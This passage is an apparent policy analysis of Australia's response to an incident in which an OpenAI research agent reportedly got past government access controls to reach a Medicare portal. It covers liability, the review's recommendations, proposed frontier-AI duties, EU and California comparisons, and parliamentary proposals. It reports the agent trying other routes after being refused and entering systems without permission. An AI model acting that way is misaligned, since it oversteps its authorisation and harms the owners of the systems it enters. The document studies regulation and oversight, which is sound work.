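OpenAI knew about the break-in by August, but no existing rule clearly required the company to report it. Australian reporting duties mostly fall on the organisation that suffers a breach, which in this case was Services Australia. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, operators of assets such as power grids have 12 hours to report the most serious cyber incidents. Services Australia did not know about the break-in and apparently lost no personal information.

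The nearest criminal offence is causing unauthorised access to restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison under the Commonwealth Criminal Code. OpenAI's location would not be a defence, because the offence covers overseas acts that have a result in Australia. The mental element would be harder to prove, because a prosecutor must show that the accused intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medicine spending, and the company says the incident was unintentional.

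A company can be guilty through its employees, agents and officers, but "agent" here means a person who acts for the company, not software. The Criminal Code also lets a prosecutor prove a company's fault by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. That would probably require evidence that managers knew their AI agents were getting past access controls and let them continue, which would be hard to prove after a first incident but easier after repeated ones.

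*Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026) describes responsibility for increasingly autonomous AI as an emerging legal question. In September, Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that in November it was still unclear whether the break-in had violated any Australian law. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution, but Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

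Several bodies could investigate the incident, but none was well placed to examine OpenAI. The Signals Directorate could study the government's servers. The federal police could investigate a suspected crime, but would need American help to compel evidence held in California. The privacy commissioner had little to investigate without personal information, and the AI Safety Institute has no power to demand documents. The joint select committee could question Kwon in public but could not penalise OpenAI. Australia therefore relied on OpenAI's own account of most of what happened inside the company.

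### "Consider" and "do" in the rapid review

The prime minister's department led the review with the cyber agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The department's *Terms of Reference* set five subjects: reporting rules for AI incidents, how roles are divided within government, what AI companies must tell the government, whether current offences and penalties deter such incidents, and how to strengthen agencies' own networks. On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

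Accepting a recommendation to "consider" something commits the government only to considering it, as with the Robodebt recommendations on automation. The three recommendations that matter most to AI companies are all of this type.

| Recommendation | Verb | Subject | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Consider | Mandatory AI safety reports with a deadline, covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents | An act that sets the deadline and defines an incident |
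| 4 | Explore | Ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them | An act that limits how the government may use the reports |
| 8 | Consider | Criminal penalties for the worst regulatory breaches, a "failure to prevent" offence, or both | Amendments to criminal law |

"Misaligned" behaviour here means a model acting against its developer's intentions. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that the recommendations do not create a duty or set a reporting rule or start date.

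The government went further than the review on incident reporting. In a separate announcement on the same day, it said that future legislation would require companies to notify it of incidents. The new offence, by contrast, is still only an option under study.

The government had the idea of reporting rules independently of the incident. On 18 September, six days before Albanese disclosed the break-in, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) described safety arrangements for frontier models in the consultation on the national standards. The tabled documents suggest that the prime minister's office did not hear of the break-in until the next day. The incident probably moved these rules up the agenda and added the regulator and the criminal law to them.

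Improving the government's own defences needs less legislation. In October, several government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said in November that the government should use the same technology to find weaknesses before others do (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Doing so could protect a portal from any intruder, including agents whose developers ignore Australian law.

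### Near misses and protected disclosure

If the agent had given up after failing to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the episode would have been a near miss, and the institute might never have known about it. A report of the attempt would still have warned other agencies that a model given an ordinary research task might try to get past their access controls.

A duty to report every such event could produce so many reports that the few serious ones would be hard to find. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 the agent tries another route after a website refuses it. The developer would have to report 100 events a day, or more than 36,000 a year, most of them trivial. A more workable rule might require prompt notice whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, and a periodic summary of failed attempts.

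Companies also have reason to fear that a report will be used against them. The review's model for protection is the "limited use" rule in the Cyber Security Act 2024. When a hacked organisation voluntarily gives information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the government generally cannot use it to take civil or regulatory action against that organisation. The rule does not prevent criminal prosecution, and a regulator can still get the same facts through its own powers.

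Extending that rule to AI developers would help them less than it helps victims of hacking. Hacking victims mostly worry about privacy fines and lawsuits, but a developer whose model did the hacking would also worry about criminal prosecution, especially if parliament created the new offence. The present rule would not protect it from prosecution. Recommendations 4 and 8 are therefore in tension. One way to reconcile them would be to protect reports of near misses but give no immunity for serious incidents, which the company would have to report anyway.

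Recommendation 4 refers to disclosures by AI developers "and others", which could include staff. An engineer who sees managers withhold an incident for a month may be the only person able to report it. Australian legal protection would help an engineer in San Francisco less, because their employment depends mainly on American law.

### The possible "failure to prevent" offence

Under the proposed offence, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the model to break in. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". According to the review, as quoted in Information Age, the offence would apply when a model "engages in harmful conduct" and its developer has not taken reasonable precautions against this.

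Australia already has an offence built this way. Since September 2024, a company has been liable if an employee or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The AI offence could put the burden of proof on the company too, or it could make the prosecution prove that the company's precautions were inadequate. The choice matters because the company holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained, tested and monitored the model.

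The June incident shows some of the difficulties. The prosecution could point out that the agent lacked safeguards that OpenAI gave its public models. OpenAI might answer that researchers need to study models without those safeguards, and that this task looked harmless. A court would need a benchmark for judging whether OpenAI took reasonable steps, and the planned safety duties could supply one. It would also have to decide whether reading aggregate statistics was harmful, given that Albanese called the direct implications "minor".

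The offence as described would cover developers but not deployers. If an Australian wholesaler told an agent to collect rivals' prices by any means available, and the agent broke into their systems, the wholesaler might deserve more blame than the company that trained the model. The developer of a model that anyone can download and alter may also have no way to stop users from removing its safeguards. A fair offence would have to allow for this, perhaps by judging the developer only on what it could have done before release.

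Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the offence as a potential world first. The review's other option, criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, would be narrower but easier to enforce. For example, a prosecutor could use dated emails to show that a company deliberately hid an incident from the regulator, and would not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done about an unfamiliar risk.

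### The six proposed duties

The duties announced on 10 November are not yet binding, but would apply to frontier AI companies "seeking to operate" in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) says the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027 but has not set a date.

A company would first have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. Because the June agent was an internal model, a law that applied only from a model's public release would not have covered it. The controls might include limits on which websites a test agent can reach, an alarm when it tries to get past a block, and protection against theft of the model. The government has not said which of these it would require.

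The company would also have to identify and manage serious risks from its models. For example, it might test whether a model can find weaknesses in hospital software, then withhold that ability or restrict who can use it. This duty is the closest to the 2024 guardrails, but it would apply only to the few companies at the frontier, not to a firm that makes an ordinary hiring tool.

Companies would have to notify the government quickly of incidents. McGuirk reports that these include misaligned behaviour, so a company might have to report an agent that ignored its instructions even if no one outside the company was harmed.

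Independent evaluation would let someone outside the company check its claims. At present the AI Safety Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Under the new duty, a company that refused could face a penalty. The usefulness of an evaluation will depend on how much access the evaluator has. An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished product will learn much less than one who can test the model without its safeguards and read the company's records of past failures.

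Each company would have to maintain and publish a safety and security framework explaining which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Large developers already publish such documents. The duty would stop a company from withdrawing its framework when it became inconvenient. However, a company could easily comply with a vague framework unless the law set minimum contents or let the regulator enforce the company's promises.

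Finally, companies would have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. Parliament would not have to amend the act for every new kind of model, but whoever writes the updates would have considerable power. The government has not said whether that would be the minister, the regulator or a standards body, or whether parliament could veto the changes.

### What is undecided about the regulator

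Xinhua describes the planned body as a "targeted regulator". Officials cited by Information Age say the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. Under that plan, the institute would test models and the regulator would enforce the law.

Much of the detail that would decide how strong the regulator is remains open:

| Question | Announced so far | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
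| Which companies? | Developers of the most technologically advanced models | A threshold based on computing power, revenue, ability or a list; the treatment of firms that adapt another company's model |
| How fast must they report? | "Rapidly" | The number of hours or days; whether time runs from the incident or its discovery; what counts as an incident |
| What penalties? | "Significant" | The maximum; whether it depends on global revenue; whether executives are liable |
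| Which foreign companies? | Those operating in Australia | Whether selling online is enough; whether a company needs a local representative |
| Who evaluates? | The AI Safety Institute | Whether private evaluators can help; what access they get; who pays |

The reporting deadline has to balance speed against accuracy. The victim needs to fix the vulnerability quickly, but a developer that has just found a suspicious log may not know which systems its agent entered, and a hurried report could be wrong. A short first notice within 72 hours, followed by a full report a month later, would meet both needs. In August, OpenAI could have told Services Australia which portal to check before finishing its own review.

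Money may limit evaluation more than law does. If, hypothetically, five companies each released four important models a year, the institute's long-term budget of A$7.9 million a year would allow A$395,000 to test each of the 20 models, provided it did nothing else. It would probably need more money, narrower tests or outside help. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified testers and investigators would come from, and wanted the government to set requirements for their skills.

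### The European Union and California

The European Union and California already regulate frontier developers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed special duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026.

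Both laws set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. The European act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 calculations. California's threshold is ten times as high, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million.

| Duty | Australia (proposed) | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Controls at every stage | Adequate protection for the model and its computers | Publish how the company protects unreleased models from theft |
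| Serious risks | Identify and manage them | Assess and reduce systemic risks; test the model against attack | Publish and follow a method for assessing catastrophic risks |
| Incident reports | Rapid notice | Without undue delay; from 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent evaluation | Must allow it | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts; the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases | Not required; must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
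| Safety framework | Maintain and publish | Required by the code, with a public summary where necessary | Publish, and review each year |
| Updating | Respond to new standards and rules | The Commission can change the thresholds | A state agency recommends new definitions to the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | Undecided | 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation |

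Neither foreign law would clearly have required OpenAI to report an incident like the one in June. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The European act's definition requires serious harm, such as death or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The code's requirement to report a serious cyber security breach involving a model within five days comes closer, but reading aggregate statistics may not have been serious enough. It is also less clear how far the European duties cover a model that a company uses only internally.

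Australia therefore cannot copy these definitions if it wants its rules to cover similar incidents. The review's wording, which covers misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, is broader than either. The European law deals better with foreign companies, because it requires developers outside the union to appoint a representative there whom regulators can hold to account. Australia similarly requires medical devices to have a local sponsor. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and Australia could use it as a model for protected disclosure.

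### Objections and replies

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher quoted in Bot Mutiny, argues that the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. His argument is persuasive against a fixed penalty like California's, since US$1 million is trivial to a company that spends billions of dollars a year on research. It is weaker against a penalty based on global revenue. At 3%, a company with revenue of A$30 billion could be fined A$900 million, and the digital duty of care shows that parliament is willing to go to 5%.

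The "failure to prevent" offence might not satisfy Walsh, because as described it applies to the company. A court cannot imprison a company, so a conviction would bring another fine and damage the company's reputation. Holding executives liable would require a separate rule, perhaps limited to those who knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

Others may doubt that Australia has enough leverage over American developers, because its market is fairly small and it wants their investment. The government answers that clear safety rules will build trust and attract investors. That is plausible for a company planning to spend billions of dollars on data centres in Queensland, because it has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

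The rules would do less to constrain companies with no Australian business. OpenAI's agent reached an Australian server without needing a customer, an office or a data centre in the country. OpenAI would presumably be covered because it sells ChatGPT to Australians, but a developer that sold nothing in Australia could run the same kind of agent and remain outside a law tied to operating there. A criminal offence that applied wherever the harm occurred would cover that developer in principle, although enforcing a judgment overseas would be difficult. Better security at agencies is the only protection that does not depend on the developer's cooperation.

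A third likely complaint is duplication. A developer might have to send three reports on one incident, to three governments with different deadlines and definitions, while its engineers are still trying to contain it. The terms of reference mention Australia's work on common international standards for incident reports, which could eventually reduce the duplication. In the meantime, Australia could accept a framework or report written for Europe if it covered the same ground, and ask only for what was missing, such as which Australian systems were involved.

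OpenAI supports mandatory reporting, so it and the government largely agree on the principle. That support commits the company to little while the threshold and deadline are undecided. A rule limited to incidents that cause serious harm would have let OpenAI handle the Medicare portal incident exactly as it did, so the company's position on which incidents must be reported will be more informative than its support for the idea.

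The government has also kept the review's findings secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the full report showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders cannot check this. In September, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) had reported that the incident exposed a series of gaps in the country's defences.

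The government has good reasons not to publish details of weaknesses in its systems, but those reasons would not explain withholding the review's assessment of which laws applied, who should have told whom, and why the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public knows about the delay mainly because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and the government tabled almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. If the government published the review without the technical details, parliament could judge whether the planned duties fit the failures the review found.

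## Proposals from parliamentarians and policy bodies

The safety duties announced in November would bind only a few developers. Members of parliament, researchers, unions and business groups have proposed other options, from a levy on data centres to a general AI act. These proposals differ mainly in who would owe duties and whether anyone could enforce them.

### The joint select committee

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence began as an opposition idea. Both houses voted to establish it on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Joint Statement*, welcomed the government's support for "the Opposition's initiative" and expected the committee to examine whether existing laws were adequate. Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired the committee with the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam as co-chair, and they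 had about three months for their work.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent representatives to Australia for the hearings, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who wants executives to face criminal liability, wrote afterwards that it was "disappointing" that committee members had not asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon harder questions. Duniam later demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied those questions (Brookes, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, 2026). Both had a point, because a committee of generalists depends on outsiders for technical questions, and Kwon was the witness who knew most about the Medicare portal incident.

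The campaign group GetUp had a different complaint, that Labor and the Coalition dominated the inquiry.

### The October letter

On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) lists the main recommendations. The committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It recommends letting companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. It also wants the government to review the protection of government data immediately and set up a continuing parliamentary inquiry that could examine new regulation quickly.

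OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in after recording it. An expert with access to the company's security records and a duty to report could have prevented most of that delay. The expert would have made less difference in the weeks before OpenAI recorded the break-in, unless they were monitoring the agents directly.

An expert employed by OpenAI might risk their job by reporting, while one employed by the Australian government could work there only if OpenAI agreed or a law made it a condition of doing business in Australia. A company might accept one government expert but is unlikely to accept one from each of 30 countries, so an arrangement shared with allies seems more realistic.

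A more basic weakness of the early-access condition is that, like the other conditions on training in Australia, it would not bind a developer that trained its model overseas. The frontier duties announced in November would apply to companies that operate in Australia, which is a much better test for this purpose.

The letter also caused a dispute about the committee's independence. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), the prime minister's office had marked up a copy before the committee sent it. A senior adviser suggested several changes and wrote "fine" beside some passages. Committee member Senator David Pocock, the independent who had tabled the government's copyright documents, said he was concerned that the adviser had "pre-vetted" the recommendations and that the committee was serving "a political purpose". Briskey and Duniam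 insisted that the committee was working independently.

The marked copy is good evidence that the prime minister's office saw the advice early and tried to influence it, but not that the committee changed anything as a result. Pocock himself said the chair had had no time to consider changes. Even so, a committee that is meant to scrutinise the government should not normally show it a draft. The office could have made any factual corrections in public after receiving the letter.

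### The final report

The committee released its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* outlines the main ones on institutions, copyright and work, and Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* outlines those on infrastructure.

| Subject | What the committee recommended | What would have to happen next |
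|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary oversight | A dedicated committee to keep watch on AI | A vote of both houses |
| Safety regulation | An AI Safety Regulator | An act that gives it powers and funding |
| Copyright | Payment for creators whose work trains AI, a simpler way to enforce it, and penalties | Probably amendments to the Copyright Act |
| Work | Government encouragement of earlier, genuine consultation before AI tools go live | No legislation, unless the government chose to make consultation compulsory |
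| Computing | Investment in data centres, with some capacity reserved for domestic use | Contracts, approval conditions or an act |
| AI training | Support for training advanced models in Australia, with conditions on the companies | Conditions in the planned national standards |
| Small business | Programs and campaigns to help smaller firms benefit from AI | Funding |

The prime minister had announced a regulator two weeks earlier, so the recommendation added more political support than substance, but that support could matter a good deal. The government needed the Greens to pass the digital duty of care because the Coalition opposed it. If the Coalition supports an AI bill based on the committee's report, the government will have a choice of partners in the Senate, and the Greens and independents will find it harder to insist on stricter terms.

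Parliament could set up the new oversight committee fastest, because it would not need a bill. But a committee created by a vote of the houses ends with that parliament, and the next one has to create it again. In 2025 the public accounts committee recommended a more durable statutory joint committee on AI and emerging technologies. Both kinds of committee would be useful for questioning the regulator every year, including about incidents that never reached the news, but neither would impose duties on companies.

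A reserved capacity rule would require data centre operators to set aside some computing capacity for local users. A university could then get processors to train a medical model even when American companies were willing to rent the whole building. But if the operator could charge the full market price, the university might not be able to afford the reserved processors, and they might sit idle.

Local technology firms had made a more direct proposal at an October hearing, calling on the government to buy from Australian companies and bypass free trade agreements if necessary (Hendry, 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). A steady government contract would probably help a small AI company more than reserved processors would, but it could leave agencies with a worse product, and trading partners could retaliate.

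On copyright, APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. Bansal is more doubtful in *AI is learning from creators’ work* (2026) and thinks the hard question is still unanswered. A right to payment does not by itself give creators control. Bansal also reports that a major plaintiff law firm is exploring a class action.

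The committee heard that workers often experience AI as something management imposes on them. Simon Crow of ADP, a payroll software company, cited the company's finding that 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week but only 13% expect it to improve their job responsibilities in the coming year. Many of the other 87% may expect no change rather than harm, but the finding suggests that frequent use has not persuaded most workers that they will benefit from AI.

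"Encouraging" consultation is a mild response to that evidence, because an employer that buys a rostering system without consulting anyone would not breach any new rule. Several technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the recommendations a solid start, provided they lead to action.

### David Pocock's dissent

CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's weekly paper, summarises Pocock's 69-page dissenting report. He accused the major parties of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians and relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'". Most of his proposals would bind data centre owners.

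The best-known proposal is a 5% levy on data centre revenue. The Point's *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'* reported that he was already promoting it in October. A centre with annual revenue of A$400 million would pay A$20 million, which is half of a A$40 million profit but only an eighth of a A$160 million profit. The advantage of taxing revenue is that a multinational can't reduce the bill by paying large fees to a related company overseas, as it sometimes can with a tax on profit.

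The levy would be harder to apply to a company that runs its own models in its own building, because it collects no rent. The legislation would have to include a way to estimate the value of the computing. Otherwise the levy would fall on operators that rent space to Australian businesses and miss the largest AI developers, the companies Pocock most wants to reach.

He also wants to pause all data centre approvals until strict rules are in place. These would ban gas as a primary power source, limit diesel generators, prevent companies from gaming the renewable energy requirement, and preserve a role for local councils. A pause follows naturally from Albanese's argument that conditions are easiest to impose before companies build. But the rules depend on legislation that may take most of 2027, and the pause would delay small centres, such as one that stores hospital records, as well as huge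 ones unless it exempted them.

Pocock would apply the rules to centres that are already operating or under construction. This would remove the incentive to rush projects through before the rules begin, although investors could fairly complain that the terms had changed after they committed their money. It should be possible to treat diesel and water differently, because an existing centre can cut its diesel use fairly quickly but cannot move to a place with more water.

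He opposes any change to copyright law without full public consultation, economic modelling and the consent of most rights holders. He would enforce existing rights and help creators and AI companies negotiate licences. The consent condition would be difficult to administer because it is unclear whether a photographer with ten pictures should count the same as a record company with a million songs.

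His data centre rules would do more than the committee's to protect local communities and the electricity grid, but they would do little for people harmed by the software that data centres run.

### A general AI act

Ed Husic launched the mandatory guardrails as industry minister, and has argued for an economy-wide AI act since losing that position. The Senate inquiry had recommended one in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). FST's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations* reports that the Financial Services Union supported the idea. The Australian Greens thought the inquiry's focus on high-risk AI was too narrow, and wanted a broader strategy to align Australian rules with those of Britain, Europe and California.

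An act like the one in the department's 2024 paper would put duties on developers and deployers, and one regulator would enforce them. This is the most direct way to close the gap in hiring and renting.

Such an act would need to cover less now than in 2024. The digital duty of care covers many chatbots, and the planned frontier duties would cover the most dangerous abilities of advanced models. An act drafted in 2027 could therefore leave out both subjects and concentrate on decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a rental home or a university place. It would be much shorter than the European act, and easier to defend against the complaint about duplication.

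Even a well-drafted AI act could miss a program like Robodebt's. The 58-year-old applicant whom a hiring tool ranked 90th could get compensation under the act only if Parliament gave her a right to sue. A regulator with 50 staff could inspect only a small share of the hiring tools in use, so most firms would comply only if they thought an inspection or a complaint was likely.

### What the experts surveyed by Good Ancestors thought

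Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on long-term risks, also wants an AI act. To support its case, it surveyed several dozen specialists in AI, law, public policy and security in 2025 for what it called a stress test of Australian legislation. They judged how likely and how harmful various threats from general-purpose AI were, and whether the government's measures against each were adequate. The threats included agents that act without authority, models that help people carry out attacks, and systems that escape human control. For every threat, a large majority judged the measures inadequate.

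Asking about specific scenarios is better than asking vaguely whether Australia is "ready for AI", because respondents have to think about which law would apply to each. The Medicare portal incident a year later also showed that the scenario of an agent acting without authority was realistic.

But the respondents were not a random sample of experts, and no list of such experts exists to sample from. People who already worry about these threats were probably more willing to take part, and the survey was run by a charity that campaigns for new legislation. A specialist in machine learning may know a lot about what an agent can do but very little about the Criminal Code. The results would be more persuasive if lawyers had separately analysed each scenario and the survey had compared their answers with everyone else's.

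The survey is also a poor guide to which law Australia needs. An expert who thinks current measures are inadequate might want an AI act, more money for the AI Safety Institute, or better security at government agencies. The questions concerned general-purpose models, so the answers are of little use for assessing hiring tools or tenant screening. The experts answered before the government proposed its frontier duties, which address several of the same threats, so it would be useful to ask them about those duties.

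### Private members' bills

Any member of parliament can introduce a bill, but the government controls most of the House's time, so bills from independents seldom pass unless the government adopts them. These bills often serve mainly to show that a few pages of law could close a narrow gap.

Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in July 2025 on tools for making child abuse material. Existing offences concern the material itself. An offender can generate images, delete them and generate more later, so police who search the computer may find the program but no images. The bill would make it a crime to download or supply technology designed to create such material, or to collect data to build it. It would not cover the misuse of a general image generator, which is not designed for that purpose. Chaney has also promoted a bill on automated decisions by government.

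Pocock's "My Face, My Rights" bill, from November 2025, covers more deepfakes than the federal offence, which applies only to sexual material. People could complain to the eSafety Commissioner about a deepfake of their face or voice, and the commissioner could order its removal. They could also sue the person who shared it. A small business owner who appears in a fake video promoting an investment scam could use both remedies without relying on the police. If the scammer were anonymous and overseas, the right to sue would be of little use, but a removal order could still work because the commissioner would send it to the platform.

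In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, the senator told the 2024 inquiry that Australia should have truth in political advertising laws, starting from the Stop the Lies Bill 2023, which the independent MP Zali Steggall introduced. South Australia already has such a law for state elections. A federal version could close part of the gap that the digital duty of care may leave around elections. It could cover a party that paid to spread a fake video of an opponent withdrawing from the race, but a supporter who posted the same video without paying anyone might not count as an advertiser. Even a fast regulator would struggle to respond in time if the video appeared the night before the vote.

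Pocock also wanted political parties to disclose where they get personal data, how they will use it, and whether it could train AI. Registered parties are largely exempt from the Privacy Act, so a party that uses a model to guess which voters are worried about crime is not bound by the rules that would apply to a large retailer. His proposal would give voters more information about such profiling but would not prevent it.

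### An AI commissioner, and a rule about missing evidence

The Australian Human Rights Commission recommended an AI safety commissioner in 2021, after a long inquiry into human rights and technology led by Edward Santow. The commissioner, an independent statutory officer, would help regulators understand AI, monitor its use, and advise government and business. Existing regulators would keep their enforcement powers.

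The AI Safety Institute now does some of this work, so the strongest remaining argument for a commissioner is independence. The institute is a branch of the department that is seeking investment from AI companies, and ministers could close it without asking Parliament, whereas abolishing a commissioner's office would require an act. A commissioner could also publish a report that embarrassed the department. However, like the institute, a commissioner could not compel a company to hand over its test results unless Parliament granted that power.

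Another of the Human Rights Commission's recommendations has had less attention but might help the rejected job applicant more. Courts and regulators can already order a company to produce information. If the company could not comply because its AI was too opaque, the Commission wanted the court or regulator to be able to assume that the missing information would have hurt the company's case (an "adverse inference"). The retailer could then no longer defend itself by saying that nobody knows why the tool ranked her 90th.

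This rule would make the deployer, which chose the tool, bear the consequences of its opacity, and give it a reason to demand explanations from the developer before buying. It would be technology-neutral and need no new regulator. It could be unfair to a small firm that bought a popular product in good faith, but a court could take this into account because it would be permitted, but not required, to draw the inference. The rule would not help an applicant who never suspected bias, because she would never ask for the evidence.

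### A model law for facial recognition

Santow later joined the Human Technology Institute, the research centre that opposed a pause on the guardrails. In 2022 the institute published a model law for facial recognition. Developers and deployers would have to assess a system's risk to human rights before using it. The law would impose stricter rules as the risk increased and ban the most dangerous uses, with exceptions. The privacy regulator would enforce the law.

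In the Bunnings dispute, for example, the model law would have required the company to assess its system before switching it on, including whether customers had a real choice and how often the system made mistakes. The assessment would still have required judgement, but the regulator could have objected before thousands of people were scanned rather than years later.

If Parliament legislated only for facial recognition, it would need another act for the next technology that caused problems. The law would not cover systems that identify people by their voice or the way they walk unless the drafters had included them. Still, a narrow act is quicker to write than a general one, and facial recognition has enough known uses for legislators to understand what they are regulating.

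### Unions and business groups

The ACTU, the national union body, has called for compulsory "AI implementation agreements", which employers would have to negotiate with their staff before introducing AI. The agreements would cover job security, retraining, privacy and openness about what the technology does. Firms without them would lose access to government contracts and research funding.

Negotiating earlier than most awards now require would let warehouse workers object to a picking target before the operator signed a software contract, while the target was still easy to change. The Fair Work Commission would be the natural body to settle disputes. The proposal covers people who do not work for the firm in less detail. A retailer's recruitment staff might negotiate strong protection for their own jobs and have no reason to ask how a hiring tool treats older applicants.

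It could also be slow. A company that updates its software every two weeks could not negotiate each change, so an agreement would need a test for which changes matter. The House employment committee took a more general position. Its chair, Lisa Chesters, said in the House of Representatives' *‘The Future of Work’ report released* (2025) that employers and workers need to share the benefits of AI.

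Business groups would prefer to finish the reviews of existing law first. Deployers would keep their current duties to the same regulators, and the law would be amended wherever a review found a gap. This option would cost businesses the least and avoid duplication. The Treasury's and the TGA's reviews suggest that it works well where a regulator is active, but nobody is responsible for reviewing the fields that lack one. A government that chose this option could fix that by assigning someone to review hiring, renting and education by a set deadline.

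### The options compared

Several of these proposals are compatible. For example, Parliament could adopt both the adverse inference rule and an AI act, and the committee's regulator could work alongside an independent commissioner. The table lists the most likely enforcer where a proposal does not specify one.

| Proposal | Who would owe duties | Who would enforce them | Gap it would close | What would remain |
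|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint committee's regulator and training conditions | Frontier AI companies; firms that train models in Australia | New AI Safety Regulator | Dependence on companies' voluntary cooperation | Hiring and renting; the training conditions would miss models trained overseas |
| Pocock's data centre rules | Data centre owners | Tax office for the levy; planning and energy bodies | Costs to communities and the grid | Harm from the software inside |
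| General AI act (Husic, Good Ancestors) | Developers and deployers | One national regulator | No duty to test high-risk tools before use | Programs that are not AI, unless included; limited inspections |
| Chaney's bill on abuse tools | People who obtain, supply or build them | Police and prosecutors | Offenders who keep the tool but delete the images | Misuse of general image generators |
| Pocock's deepfake bill | People who share deepfakes; platforms | eSafety Commissioner; courts | Non-sexual deepfakes | Anonymous offenders overseas |
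| Truth in political advertising | Political advertisers | An electoral regulator | Paid election deepfakes | Unpaid posts; fakes released just before a vote |
| AI commissioner (Human Rights Commission) | No new duties on companies | Existing regulators, with its advice | Lack of independent expertise | Access to companies' test results |
| Adverse inference rule (Human Rights Commission) | Organisations ordered to produce evidence | Courts and regulators | Opacity as a defence | People who never suspect a problem |
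| Facial recognition law (Human Technology Institute) | Developers and deployers | Privacy regulator | Uncertainty before a system goes live | Every other kind of AI |
| AI implementation agreements (ACTU) | Employers | Fair Work Commission | Consultation that comes too late | Job applicants and customers |
| Reviews of existing law (business groups) | Mostly deployers, as now | Existing regulators | Gaps that the reviews find | Fields with no regulator to review them |
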